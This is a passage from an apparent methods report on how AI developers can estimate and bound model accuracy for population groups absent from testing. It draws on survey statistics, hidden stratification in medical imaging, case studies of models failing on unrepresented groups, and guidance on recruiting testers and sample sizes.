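The method can also handle test tasks that differ from real use if the developer weights each result by how common its task is in real use relative to the test. This ratio has to be known and can't exceed a fixed limit. A developer could adapt the method to count new user groups instead of new failures, but the same condition would exclude the chatbot's empty cell, because the ratio for a group with no chance of entering the test would require dividing by zero, as with the reweighted raters.

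Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, come closer to measuring coverage. They ask what share of real use falls into situations with fewer than a chosen number of examples in the data. With a minimum of five, they report about 95% both for movement data from wearable devices and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. They present the method as an application of Good-Turing, but they calculated these figures from the observed shares, so the hospital figure is the share of the 275 admissions whose diagnosis code appeared fewer than five times. With a minimum of one, this calculation would always give zero, because an unseen diagnosis has an observed share of zero.

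The similarity between the two domains is also weak evidence of a general rule, because the result depends on how finely the researchers divide the data. In another wearable dataset, also dividing the data by sensor tilt and movement intensity increased the number of situations from 14 to 78 and raised the share with too few examples.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the estimate to made-up answers about arbitrary facts, using the share of training examples that occur only once. None of these AI studies estimates how many people a test left out.

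### Respondent-driven sampling

Respondent-driven sampling can reach a group that appears on no list if its members know each other. Researchers give coupons to a few first participants, called seeds, who pass them on to acquaintances in the same group. Anyone who brings a coupon can take part and receives more coupons to hand out. People with more contacts in the group are more likely to receive a coupon, so analysts usually give them less weight. For example, someone with 20 contacts counts half as much as someone with 10.

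*Burden and characteristics of HIV infection among female sex workers in Kampala* describes a survey that began with nine seeds. Each participant at first received three coupons, but so many came back that the researchers reduced the number to two and later to one. They turned away women who got their coupon from a stranger, because the method assumes that recruiter and recruit know each other.

The main weakness is that the sample depends on the seeds and on who knows whom. If homeless people in two districts never meet and all the seeds come from one district, the coupons will never reach the other. Longer recruitment chains reduce the seeds' influence, but *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2009) warns that typical studies may stop too soon, especially in populations divided into close-knit clusters. According to *Linked Ego Networks* (2012), real studies rarely meet the method's assumptions.

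Friends also tend to resemble each other, so each new recruit adds less information than a stranger would. *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling* (2013) notes that estimates can vary greatly from sample to sample even when every assumption holds. With a design effect of 4, for instance, 400 recruits would give estimates only as precise as those from 100 people drawn at random. Respondent-driven sampling describes the members of a group but does not by itself show how many there are.

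### Network scale-up

Network scale-up estimates a group's size by asking a sample of the general population about people they know. For example, if respondents have 100,000 connections in total and 5,000 of them are to people who inject drugs, the method estimates that 5% of the population injects drugs (Feehan and Salganik, 2014, *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method*).

Few people can say how many others they know, so researchers ask how many people they know in groups whose size is on record, such as doctors or widowers. If doctors are 0.5% of the population and respondents know two doctors on average, then respondents know about 400 people on average.

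The main weakness is that people don't know everything about their acquaintances, a problem researchers call transmission error. If respondents are aware of only half of their connections to people who inject drugs, the 5% becomes 2.5%. The method also assumes that respondents remember their acquaintances accurately and that people mix at random, although a homeless person probably knows fewer office workers than a teacher does. *Estimating population size using the network scale up method* (2013) simulated data without random mixing and found that a model designed for the problem had an average error a modest 12% lower than the basic method's.

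Feehan and Salganik's own remedy starts from the fact that every report about a member of the group is also a report that some member receives:

size of group = total reports / average reports per member

If all the capital's adults would report a total of 6,000 connections to homeless people, and an average of three adults know that each homeless person is homeless, there are 2,000 homeless people. This method works even if many acquaintances don't know that the person is homeless, but it fails if respondents wrongly describe housed people as homeless. It also requires interviewing a sample of homeless people to find out how many of their acquaintances know. Respondent-driven sampling could supply that sample, but it would introduce its own errors.

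### Proposals for AI developers

A developer could adapt the census and public health methods to its own records, but these uses are proposals, and some obvious choices of data would fail. Suppose the two lists are the developer's account records and its support tickets. If people need an account to file a ticket, nobody can be on the second list alone, so the formula will always estimate that no one is missing from both. An in-person survey by a community organisation would make a better second list. The organisation's members might still be more likely than other people to have accounts, so the developer should publish estimates for several odds ratios. Matching the lists also requires names or phone numbers, which people may have good reason to withhold.

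A company could use its support tickets to make a Good-Turing estimate of what share of future tickets will come from kinds of users it has not yet seen. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn that the method needs a record of every encounter, not a list with one entry per defect. If support staff merged all tickets from the same kind of user, every kind would appear once and the estimate would be 100%.

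For network scale-up, the company could add two questions to a telephone survey, asking how many people the respondent knows and how many of them belong to the hidden group. *Error Bounds for the Network Scale-Up Method* (2024) describes this basic pair of questions. The company could recruit testers from the group through respondent-driven sampling, giving the first coupons to people from different districts and different services.

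The company may not need a precise estimate. If the country has four million adults, the three estimates of the capital's homeless population, from 1,550 to 2,900, range from 0.04% to 0.07% of that total. Under any of them, a random sample of 2,000 adults would include about one homeless person from the capital, so the company would have to recruit homeless testers separately.

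## What can be said about a group that cannot be observed

The chatbot company has no test results from older minority-language speakers, and no analysis of its other results can show how accurate the chatbot is for them. Two populations that differed only in this group would give the company the same test results.

| Group | Share of adults | Accuracy in population A | Accuracy in population B |
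|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–64, majority language | 60% | 92% | 92% |
| Aged 65 or over, majority language | 20% | 84% | 84% |
| Aged 18–64, minority language | 15% | 80% | 80% |
| Aged 65 or over, minority language | 5% | 90% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 88.5% | 86.0% |

All the testers come from the first three groups, so any results the company might collect are equally likely in A and B. A statistical method gives the same estimate from the same results, whichever population they came from. The true figure for the missing group is 90% in A and 40% in B, so an estimate of 65% is 25 points too low for A and 25 points too high for B. Any other estimate is further off for one of them. Filling the empty cell with a regression means assuming one of the populations that fit the results.

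Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes identification problems like this one from statistical imprecision. A larger sample reduces imprecision but does not resolve an identification problem. He also criticises scientists who respond by choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Here, the simplest hypothesis is probably that the chatbot works as well for the missing group as for everyone else. Manski knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

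Only results from the missing group can distinguish A from B. If the company tested the model on ten people from the group, it would expect nine right answers in A and four in B.

The same argument applies when the group's size is also unknown, as with the capital's homeless adults. Even the highest estimate put them at 0.07% of the country's adults, so including them would change the national accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The chatbot's accuracy for them could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

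### Hidden stratification

Some groups can't be identified by any recorded characteristic, so a developer can't tell whether the test included them or how well the model worked for them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They studied a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87, where 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

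About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. The AUC was 0.94 for those cases and 0.77 for the rest, so the model did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. The test labels did not record drains, and a radiologist noticed the pattern only by looking through the model's mistakes. If every collapsed lung in the test set had had a drain, the AUC would have been 0.94 and the radiologist would have had no mistakes on untreated patients to find.

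The chatbot's results could hide a similar gap. Suppose that 160 of the 1,600 younger majority-language testers have trouble reading, but nobody recorded this. The chatbot gave this cell 128 wrong answers, so its accuracy for the cell is 92%. That figure is consistent with any accuracy for the 160 testers from 20%, if they received all the wrong answers, to 100%, if they received none.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to look for hidden groups. In one, experts list the important subtypes in advance and label them in the test data, but they may not think of the one that matters. Such labels showed that a model that found 98.1% of hip fractures overall found only 90.0% of subtle ones. In another, auditors search the model's errors for patterns, but they may overlook a rare one.

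The third way is to have software cluster similar cases and compare error rates across clusters. In the lung data, drains appeared in 17% of cases in a high-error cluster and 84% in a low-error cluster. But in a set of bone X-rays, clustering barely separated images with metal hardware from those without. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests one possible reason. Clustering usually relies on a neural network's internal description of each image, but training filters out details that seem irrelevant, and those details may be what distinguishes the hidden group.

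A developer who finds a hidden group can label and measure it. All three approaches need at least some members of the group in the test data.

### Worst-case bounds

The company can still limit what the missing group does to the overall average, because accuracy can't be below 0% or above 100%. With *w* for the uncovered share and *C* for the covered mean, accuracy for the whole population lies between:

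(1 − *w*)*C* and (1 − *w*)*C* + *w*

If every answer the chatbot gave to older minority-language speakers were wrong, its accuracy for all adults would be (1 − *w*)*C* = 0.95 × 88.4% = 84.0%, and if every answer were right, it would be 89.0%. This interval is always as wide as the uncovered share, here 5 points. The average is therefore known fairly closely, even though accuracy for the missing group could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

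If the uncovered share is uncertain, the company can use the largest plausible value. With an uncovered share of 10% and the same covered mean, the interval would run from 79.6% to 89.6%.

*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies the same formula to election polls, where most people never respond. For a *New York Times*/Siena College poll in the summer of 2024, pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump. The poll's published margin of error was 2.8 points, but if we assume nothing about everyone else, Trump's true share could have been anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

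*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 and then abandoned them as too conservative. These bounds are more useful when only 5% of the population is missing. They also require an outcome with limits, so they can't cap a chatbot's average response time.

If the company must publish a single figure, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the interval, here 86.5%, because it can't be wrong by more than 2.5 points. The covered mean of 88.4% could be 4.4 points too high. But reporting the midpoint means assuming 50% accuracy for the missing group, and the company has no evidence for that either, so the full interval is more informative.

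The interval from 84.0% to 89.0% ignores sampling error in the results for the three covered cells. Including that error widens the interval to roughly 82% to 91%. Both intervals are valid only if the testers in each cell resemble the cell's other members. If 40% of older majority-language speakers are offline and the company assumes nothing about them, the uncovered share rises from 5% to 13% and the interval becomes 77.3% to 90.3% before allowing for sampling error.

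### Adding a limit on the gap

The company can narrow the interval by assuming that accuracy for the missing group is at most *d* points below the covered mean. Accuracy for the whole population is then at least *C* − *wd*. If *d* is 20, that minimum is 88.4 − 0.05 × 20, or 87.4%.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the bounds, so readers can stop at the last assumption they believe.

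| Assumptions, each added to those above | Accuracy for the missing group | Accuracy for all adults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 84.0–89.0% |
| At most 20 points below the covered mean | 68.4–100% | 87.4–89.0% |
| No higher than for younger minority-language speakers | 68.4–80% | 87.4–88.0% |
| The age and language gaps add up | 72% | 87.6% |

The company could defend the 20-point limit by pointing out that its worst result in a covered cell, 80%, is only 8.4 points below the covered mean. It would have a stronger case if it had measured gaps for similar groups using the same model.

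A critic could use the company's own results to challenge the limit. Of the earlier estimates for the empty cell, the 72% from adding the gaps is within the limit, but the 65% from multiplying the odds and the 60% from multiplying the error rates are not. The company would have to justify adding the gaps or raise its limit. A 30-point limit would lower the guaranteed figure to 86.9%.

The critic could also ask why the group is missing. If its members couldn't join because they don't read the majority language, the gap measured among minority-language speakers who do read it may be a poor guide to the gap for them. The chatbot might also fail abruptly, for example if it doesn't recognise a dialect. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) considers limits that assume smoothness, meaning that similar cases have similar outcomes. This assumption might be reasonable for an 82-year-old when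 the test includes people of 80, but there may be no comparable closeness between two languages.

Another approach is to start from the claim and work out what would make it false. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) does this for experiments that exclude part of the target population, for instance by working out what it would take to reduce the average effect of a treatment to zero. Suppose the chatbot company wants to advertise an accuracy of at least 87%. That claim is false if accuracy for the missing group is below 60%. Multiplying the error rates gives exactly 60%, so the claim has no margin for error. A claim of at least 85% would be false only if accuracy for the group were below 20%.

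The company's choice of limit has little effect on the average, since raising *d* by 10 points lowers it by only half a point. But the lower bound for the missing group depends entirely on that limit, so if a company publishes "at least 68.4%" for older minority-language speakers, the figure rests on the company's own assumption.

### Meng's error identity

Bounds describe how large an error could be. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for the error that actually occurred:

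error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the data and *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population. The data defect correlation, *ρ*, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the data and the outcome.

This formula is an exact version of the covariance formula given earlier, because it uses who was actually included rather than each person's chance of inclusion. The error equals the covariance between inclusion and outcome, divided by *f*. Inclusion is a yes-or-no variable with a standard deviation of √(*f*(1 − *f*)), so the covariance is *ρ* × √(*f*(1 − *f*)) × *σ*. Dividing this by *f* gives the formula.

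If the chatbot's accuracy for the missing group is 70%, the raw figure of 90.2% is 2.7 points too high. With 2,000 testers from four million adults, √((1 − *f*) / *f*) is about 45 and *σ* is about 33 points, so *ρ* is only about 0.0018. Even so, the 2.7-point error is as large as the typical error of a random sample of only 150 people.

Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between being in a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election and supporting Trump. With that correlation, an estimate based on answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400.

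The developer can't calculate *ρ* from the test data, because everyone in the data was included. If they could, they could also use the formula to find the true average, which the comparison of populations A and B rules out. Meng suggests calculating the correlations in past cases where the truth later became known, such as elections, and using them to judge how large the next error might be.

### The US vaccination surveys

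COVID-19 vaccination was such a case, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses given. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three online surveys of US adults with the CDC's count in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*. The ranges below allow for a 5% error in that count.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Who could be invited | Overestimate in May 2021, in points |
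|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 (14–20) |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Households with a known mobile number or email address | 14 (11–17) |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Members of a panel recruited by post | 4.2 (1–7) |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April 2021, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have been.

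Weighting did not solve the problem. The Facebook survey didn't weight by education and underrepresented people without a degree by nearly 20 points. But the Household Pulse survey, which weighted by both education and race, was still off by 14 points.

Missing coverage also cannot explain the whole error. The Household Pulse survey could contact about 81% of the households on the Census Bureau's address list. By the coverage-bias identity, omitting the other 19% could have caused a 14-point error only if their vaccination rate was about 74 points lower than that of the households the survey could contact. Much of the error probably came from who chose to respond, and Meng's correlation combines the effects of coverage and response.

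Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, replied to an early version of the study in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination but say they designed it to track changes and compare places. A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did on 27 March 2021. Bradley and colleagues note that the survey team had nevertheless published estimates of the national rate.

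Reinhart and Tibshirani also warn that the correlation *ρ* can rise even if a survey selects people the same way. If the chatbot company used the same method to recruit 200,000 testers instead of 2,000, the error would still be 2.7 points, but *ρ* would be about ten times as large. The error is therefore easier to interpret than *ρ*.

The same defence would apply to some uses of a biased AI test. If the company tests two versions of the chatbot on similar testers, it can learn which works better for the people it reached, even if both scores are too high. It still won't know whether the new version is worse for older minority-language speakers.

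Past errors can also be a poor guide to future ones. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination figures and found a median error of 9.8 points. Seven of the eight earliest surveys underestimated the rate, but most later ones overestimated it. A correction based on the early surveys would have made most later estimates worse.

### Worst-case subpopulation tests

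*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) presents a test that seems to offer a way around these limits. The user chooses a proportion, such as 5%, and the characteristics whose mix may change. Using only existing data, the test finds the subpopulation of that size with the highest expected error. It selects people by their characteristics rather than picking out individual wrong answers.

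If both age and language may vary, the worst 5% of the chatbot's testers are the 100 younger minority-language speakers, with an accuracy of 80%. To isolate the effect of language, the user can also hold the age mix fixed, so that the method must take 5% of each age group. It then selects 85 younger minority-language speakers and 15 older majority-language speakers, because the data contain no older minority-language speakers. The worst-case accuracy becomes 80.6%.

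Neither figure is a worst case for the country, since accuracy for the missing group could be far below 80%. Subbaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their method can change how often situations occur but can't evaluate a model in situations absent from the data. For example, data from an emergency department can't reliably show how a model will perform in intensive care. The test is still useful for finding weaknesses among the people a developer did reach.

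### Inferring unrecorded groups from proxies

Other methods try to correct for groups that nobody recorded. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) considers a model trained at one hospital and used at another, where the same hidden groups, such as patients with different incomes, occur in different proportions. The paper proves that the best predictions for the second hospital can be worked out without observing who belongs to which group.

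The proof requires two extra kinds of data from the first hospital. One is a proxy, an imperfect sign of group membership such as the region where a patient lives. The other is a set of "concepts", such as a doctor's notes on an infection, which must account for the whole link between the patient's data and the diagnosis within each group. The second hospital only has to supply its patients' data, not their diagnoses.

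The method also requires that only the sizes of the groups differ between the hospitals, so within a group the data and diagnoses must be related in the same way at both. The proxy must have at least as many categories as there are hidden groups. Every group at the second hospital must also be present at the first, because the method weights each group's contribution by its share at the second hospital divided by its share at the first, and a group absent from the first would require dividing by zero.

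A chatbot developer might adapt this approach to people who have trouble reading, if some of them took part in testing and the developer had a suitable proxy. It would not work for older minority-language speakers, because none took part.

Participation can also depend on the outcome, as when people who get a wrong answer quit the test. *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) develops a correction for this. It applies the correction to a Spanish survey about mood during the pandemic, in which cheerful people may have been more willing to respond. The correction assumes specific mathematical forms for both participation and the outcome.

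It also needs a way to separate the two, such as a characteristic that is related to the outcome but does not affect participation once the outcome and the other characteristics are known. Everyone must also have had some chance of taking part, so the method could help with testers who quit after a wrong answer, but not with people who could never join the platform.

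## Testing the missing groups, with real people or simulated ones

In three cases, researchers trained a model on data with few or no members of a group, then tested it on that group. Each time, the model did worse than its ordinary test results suggested.

Asudeh and colleagues trained a classifier on COMPAS, the criminal records they had searched for maximal uncovered patterns. It predicted from sex, age, race and marital status whether someone had reoffended. Of the 100 Hispanic women in the data, they kept 20 for testing and added the other 80 to the training data 20 at a time. With no Hispanic women in training, the classifier correctly classified fewer than half of the 20, compared with 76% of people in a random test set. Its accuracy for Hispanic women rose as they added more, and the gains slowed after about 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76%, because Hispanic women were only about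 1.5% of the records.

Twenty people are too few to show precisely how accurate the classifier was for Hispanic women. If it was right about 9 of them, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 23% to 68%, so its accuracy for this group was probably below average. When the researchers removed other groups from training, accuracy was 39% for women listed under "other races" and 59% for men in that category. They infer that the men had more in common with the defendants who remained.

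The second case has a known cause, which is that healthy young children have larger hearts relative to their chests than adults do. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, trained models to detect enlarged hearts on four collections of mostly adult chest X-rays. They then ran the models on X-rays of healthy children aged 10 or under from a Vietnamese hospital, so every enlarged heart the models reported was a false alarm. False alarms were more common in younger children, whichever collection the model was trained on. A blog post of the same title by three of the researchers, Lu, Hua and Erdman, reports an error rate as high as 50% at ages 0–1. Among healthy adults, false alarms had no consistent relation to age, so testing on adults would not have revealed the problem. The study can't show how many enlarged hearts the models would miss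 in children, because none of the children had one.

The third case is a model that sorts pregnant women by risk. According to Yesil Science's *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (2026), its developers trained it on Asian datasets and then tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. Its AUC fell from 0.964 to 0.865 (0.5 is no better than guessing). At a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of lower-risk women, it found 74.5% of high-risk women, down from 95.7%. The average gap between predicted and actual risk grew from 4.5 to 23.4 percentage points.

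The word "fail" fits the model's predicted risks but is too strong for its ranking, since an AUC of 0.865 is still useful. The model did worst in the third of women with the highest blood glucose, where its AUC was 0.581 (confidence interval 0.430 to 0.732, which includes 0.5, the value for random guessing). The false-positive rate in this group was 66.7%, meaning the model wrongly flagged two-thirds of the women who were not at high risk. Yesil Science describes this as misclassifying two-thirds of diabetic women, but the rate excludes women who were at high risk, and a woman can be in the top third without having diabetes.

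### Absence from training and absence from testing

The COMPAS experiment isolates the effect of training data, because the researchers changed only the training set and tested on the same 20 women each time. In most real cases, a group missing from the training data is also missing from the test data, because developers take both from the same source. Erdman and colleagues reviewed 46 papers from a medical imaging conference and found that 37 used public datasets. Children were under 1% of patients in the public datasets that gave ages, compared with 4% of imaging examinations in seven US healthcare systems. Zamora Hua, Heller and colleagues updated the study in *Underrepresentation of children in public medical imaging datasets* (2026). *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026), a summary from Cincinnati Children's, the hospital that led the study, reports 6,026 images of children out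 of 512,608 with a known age, or 1.2%.

The health chatbot, though, probably runs on a language model trained on at least some text in the minority language, so a collapse like the one in COMPAS is less likely than if the training data had included none. The three cases are therefore a reason to test the chatbot with older speakers of the minority language, but they aren't enough to predict the result.

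Performance sometimes holds up. When the maternal-risk researchers trained models only on data from one of their sources, the AUC in Nigeria was 0.920, but with another source it was 0.816. They tested both sets of models on the same Nigerian women, so part of the drop came from the choice of training data rather than from anything about Nigeria.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries act as customers of an AI shopping assistant. Among 18- to 34-year-olds, the assistant completed 49.2% of tasks for white American speakers of standard English, 46.2% for Indians, 43.7% for Nigerians and 43.5% for Kenyans. The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but each group had only about 40 people doing four tasks each, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups is at least 11 points. The results therefore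 rule out a very large gap but not a moderate one. The study also included only people who were proficient in English.

### Ranking the gaps

A developer can seldom afford to test every missing group at once. It can rank the groups by how many people are affected, how much harm a wrong answer could do and how much worse the model could plausibly perform for them. Multiplying the three gives a rough count of extra serious errors. Suppose the chatbot's country has four million adults and every member of each group asks one question.

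| Gap | Adults | Assumed drop in accuracy | Wrong answers that cause serious harm | Extra serious errors | Per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline majority-language speakers aged 65 or over | 320,000 | 14 points | 5% | 2,240 | 7 |
| Minority-language speakers aged 65 or over | 200,000 | 16 points | 5% | 1,600 | 8 |
| Homeless adults in the capital | 2,000 | 20 points | 10% | 40 | 20 |

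The offline group ranks first by total errors and homeless adults rank last, but the order reverses when groups are ranked by risk per person. A company that ranked groups only by total errors would never test a small group, however dangerous the chatbot was for its members. It could divide most of its budget according to total errors and also test any group whose risk per person is above a fixed limit.

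The assumed drops are guesses, and changing them can change the ranking. If accuracy for older minority-language speakers were 60%, the drop would be 28 points and the group would move to the top, with 2,800 serious errors. The company should therefore recalculate the ranking across the whole range of accuracies it considers plausible, including any bounds it has worked out. A wide range is a reason to test a group early, because the results are more likely to change the ranking.

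Specialists can sometimes predict a difference before anyone runs a test. Doctors already used a different threshold for an enlarged heart in children, so a developer who asked a paediatrician would have put young children near the top of the list. For the chatbot, a nurse who works with older minority-language speakers might know that they use a traditional name for a common illness.

### Choosing a new frame

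The company needs another sampling frame to reach people the platform can't invite, and the best choice depends on what kept the group out.

In area sampling, the company selects districts at random from a map, lists the homes in each, selects homes from those lists and then selects adults within them. Every adult with a home has a known chance of selection, whether or not they are online, but homeless people and care-home residents need separate arrangements.

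The method is expensive for small groups. Only one adult in 20 is an older minority-language speaker, so the company would have to question about 6,200 adults to find 310, even if nobody refused.

The company can save some of this work if the group is concentrated in certain places. Suppose half of the group lives in districts that hold 10% of all adults, so that one adult in 4 there belongs to it, compared with one in 36 elsewhere. The company could find 240 testers in those districts by questioning 960 adults, and 80 testers elsewhere by questioning 2,880, for a total of 3,840. For both halves of the group to count equally, it must give each of the 80 three times as much weight, which reduces the effective sample size from 320 to 240. Recruiting 240 testers in proportion to where the group lives would require questioning 4,800 adults, so concentrating the search saves a fifth of the work.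 Skipping the other districts would save far more but would leave out half the group.

Recruiting from a second list can be cheaper. If the company can lawfully recruit through a pension register that covers everyone aged 65 or over, one person in five on it will speak the minority language, so finding 310 testers takes about 1,550 contacts. Some people on the register will also belong to the original platform and so have two chances of being selected. The company can correct for this by asking testers whether they belong to the platform and giving less weight to those who do.

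Community partners, such as a language association or a local clinic, can often recruit faster because people already trust them. But their contacts are not a random sample. For example, someone who attends a weekly club is probably healthier and better connected than someone who rarely leaves home. Using several different kinds of partners reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Seshadri and colleagues recruited mainly through the online platform Prolific, but it was of limited use in Nigeria, so they relied on participants there to recruit others.

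Even with a suitable frame, some groups are hard to recruit. In the United States, the same researchers wanted about 40 people in each combination of age and dialect, but found only 22 Black speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over. The assistant completed 33.4% of this group's tasks, the lowest rate of any group. If the researchers had dropped the group for being too small, they would have missed their most worrying result.

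The new test must also remove every other barrier to taking part. An interviewer with a tablet can reach people who are offline, but the instructions must be in the minority language. The interviewer should let people type or dictate their own questions, because an interviewer who rewords a vague question would make the chatbot look better than it is.

Meeting people in person also avoids a newer problem with online recruits, some of whom have an AI model write their answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared AI-written and human answers to an open question about drone operators' use of personal data. It reports that the AI-written answers were more alike and had a median length of 31 words, against 12 for the human ones. If a tester had an AI model write the health question, the question would lack the misspellings and gaps that the test was meant to include.

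### How many people to test

The number of testers depends on how precise the result has to be. For a simple random sample with expected accuracy *p* and a 95% margin of error *d*, the number needed is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

If the chatbot is about 72% accurate for older minority-language speakers, estimating that accuracy with a margin of error of 5 points requires testing about 310 of them (3.84 × 0.72 × 0.28 / 0.0025).

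| Expected accuracy | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 1,068 |
| 72% | 78 | 310 | 861 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 385 |

A company with no idea what result to expect should use the row for 50%, which requires the most people. It also needs more people if it recruits several from each neighbourhood, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. With *b* testers from each neighbourhood and a correlation of *r* between neighbours' results, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (*b* − 1)*r*. Ten testers per neighbourhood and a correlation of 0.05 give a factor of 1.45, which raises the requirement from 310 people to about 450.

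These numbers are for learning about the group itself. Correcting the national average takes far fewer people, because the group is only 5% of adults. The margin of error for all adults would be about 1.8 points with 30 testers from the empty cell and about 1.7 with 310. A company that cares only about the national average therefore has little reason to test more than a few dozen people from the group, even though 30 testers would leave a margin of about 16 points for the group itself.

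Comparing two groups takes more people in each than measuring either one alone. If accuracy were 72% among 310 older minority-language speakers, it would be 8 points below the 80% among younger ones, but the margin of error on that gap would be more than 9 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the younger group, which has only 100 testers, so the company should add people there too.

Rare but serious failures need a different calculation. Suppose clinicians review the answers given to 300 testers and find none dangerous. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When no failures are found, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of testers. If one of the 300 testers gets a dangerous answer, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

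A limit of 1% may not be reassuring, because it would allow up to 2,000 dangerous answers if all 200,000 older minority-language speakers asked one question each. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 testers with no failures. Finding no failures is also weak evidence unless the clinicians can recognise a dangerous answer in the minority language.

The company can test in stages to avoid wasting money. If the chatbot answers only 15 of the first 30 people correctly, the exact confidence interval runs from 31% to 69%, which is bad enough to justify fixing the chatbot before recruiting 280 more. After the fix, the company should test the chatbot with new people, because the first 30 helped shape the new version.

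### Filling several gaps with few recruits

One new tester can help to fill several gaps. Suppose the chatbot company also records whether people live in the countryside and whether they left school early. It finds that the test has nobody with any of these five pairs of characteristics:

- aged 65 or over, minority language
- aged 65 or over, left school early
- minority language, countryside
- countryside, left school early
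- aged 18–64, countryside

Asudeh and colleagues treat this as a hitting-set problem, which means finding the fewest kinds of people who together match every pattern. Finding the true minimum can take impractically long when there are many characteristics, so they use a greedy method. It repeatedly picks the kind of person who matches the most unfilled patterns and crosses those patterns off, until none remain.

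Here, it first picks people aged 65 or over who speak the minority language, live in the countryside and left school early. They match the first four patterns. Anyone aged 18–64 in the countryside then matches the fifth. With a minimum of 30 people per pattern, the company needs 60 new testers, instead of the 150 it would need if it recruited separately for each pattern.

The greedy method can pick more kinds of people than the minimum needed, but only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of patterns. After the researchers ruled out combinations that did not matter, the method selected five kinds of people to add to COMPAS, including widowed Hispanic people aged 20 to 40.

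The method keeps the number of recruits low, but not necessarily the cost. Older, rural minority-language speakers who left school early may be the hardest people in the country to find, so recruiting two groups that are easier to reach might cost less.

A more serious weakness is that all 30 people who fill the first four gaps have the same four characteristics. They bring the count for "aged 65 or over, minority language" to 30, but they include nobody from a town and nobody who stayed in school. If the chatbot does badly for them, the company can't tell whether age, language, schooling or location is responsible. The method is a good way to look for failures among people with several disadvantages at once, but measuring accuracy for older minority-language speakers in general requires a sample drawn from the whole group.

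### Simulated users as a first probe

A company could instead use a language model to simulate people from the missing groups. In an afternoon, the model might generate 10,000 questions from imagined older speakers of a minority language, without the company recruiting anyone. Researchers have compared such simulated users with real people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of AI customer-service agents in which a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer with the same agent, then compared them with 31 simulators. Their index rates similarity from 0 to 100 by averaging six scores: four for behaviour, such as style and reactions to mistakes, one for how often the agent succeeds, and one for ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate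 batches of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

The simulated customers were too polite and too similar to each other, and they gave all their information at once. When the agent made a mistake, they changed course without complaining. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this makes the test too easy. The gap was smaller for task outcomes than for style. GPT-4o's average error on success rates was 9.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between batches of people. A simulator that doesn't sound human may therefore still give a fair estimate of an agent's average success rate.

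An average can still be wrong for particular groups. Seshadri and colleagues compared success rates with real and simulated customers on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, at six levels of difficulty. The average gap was 11.7 points for white Americans who speak standard English and 20.3 points for Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. The agent also completed 39.4% of tasks for the second group, compared with 50.6% for the first, and this difference was nearly 19 points among people aged 55 or over.

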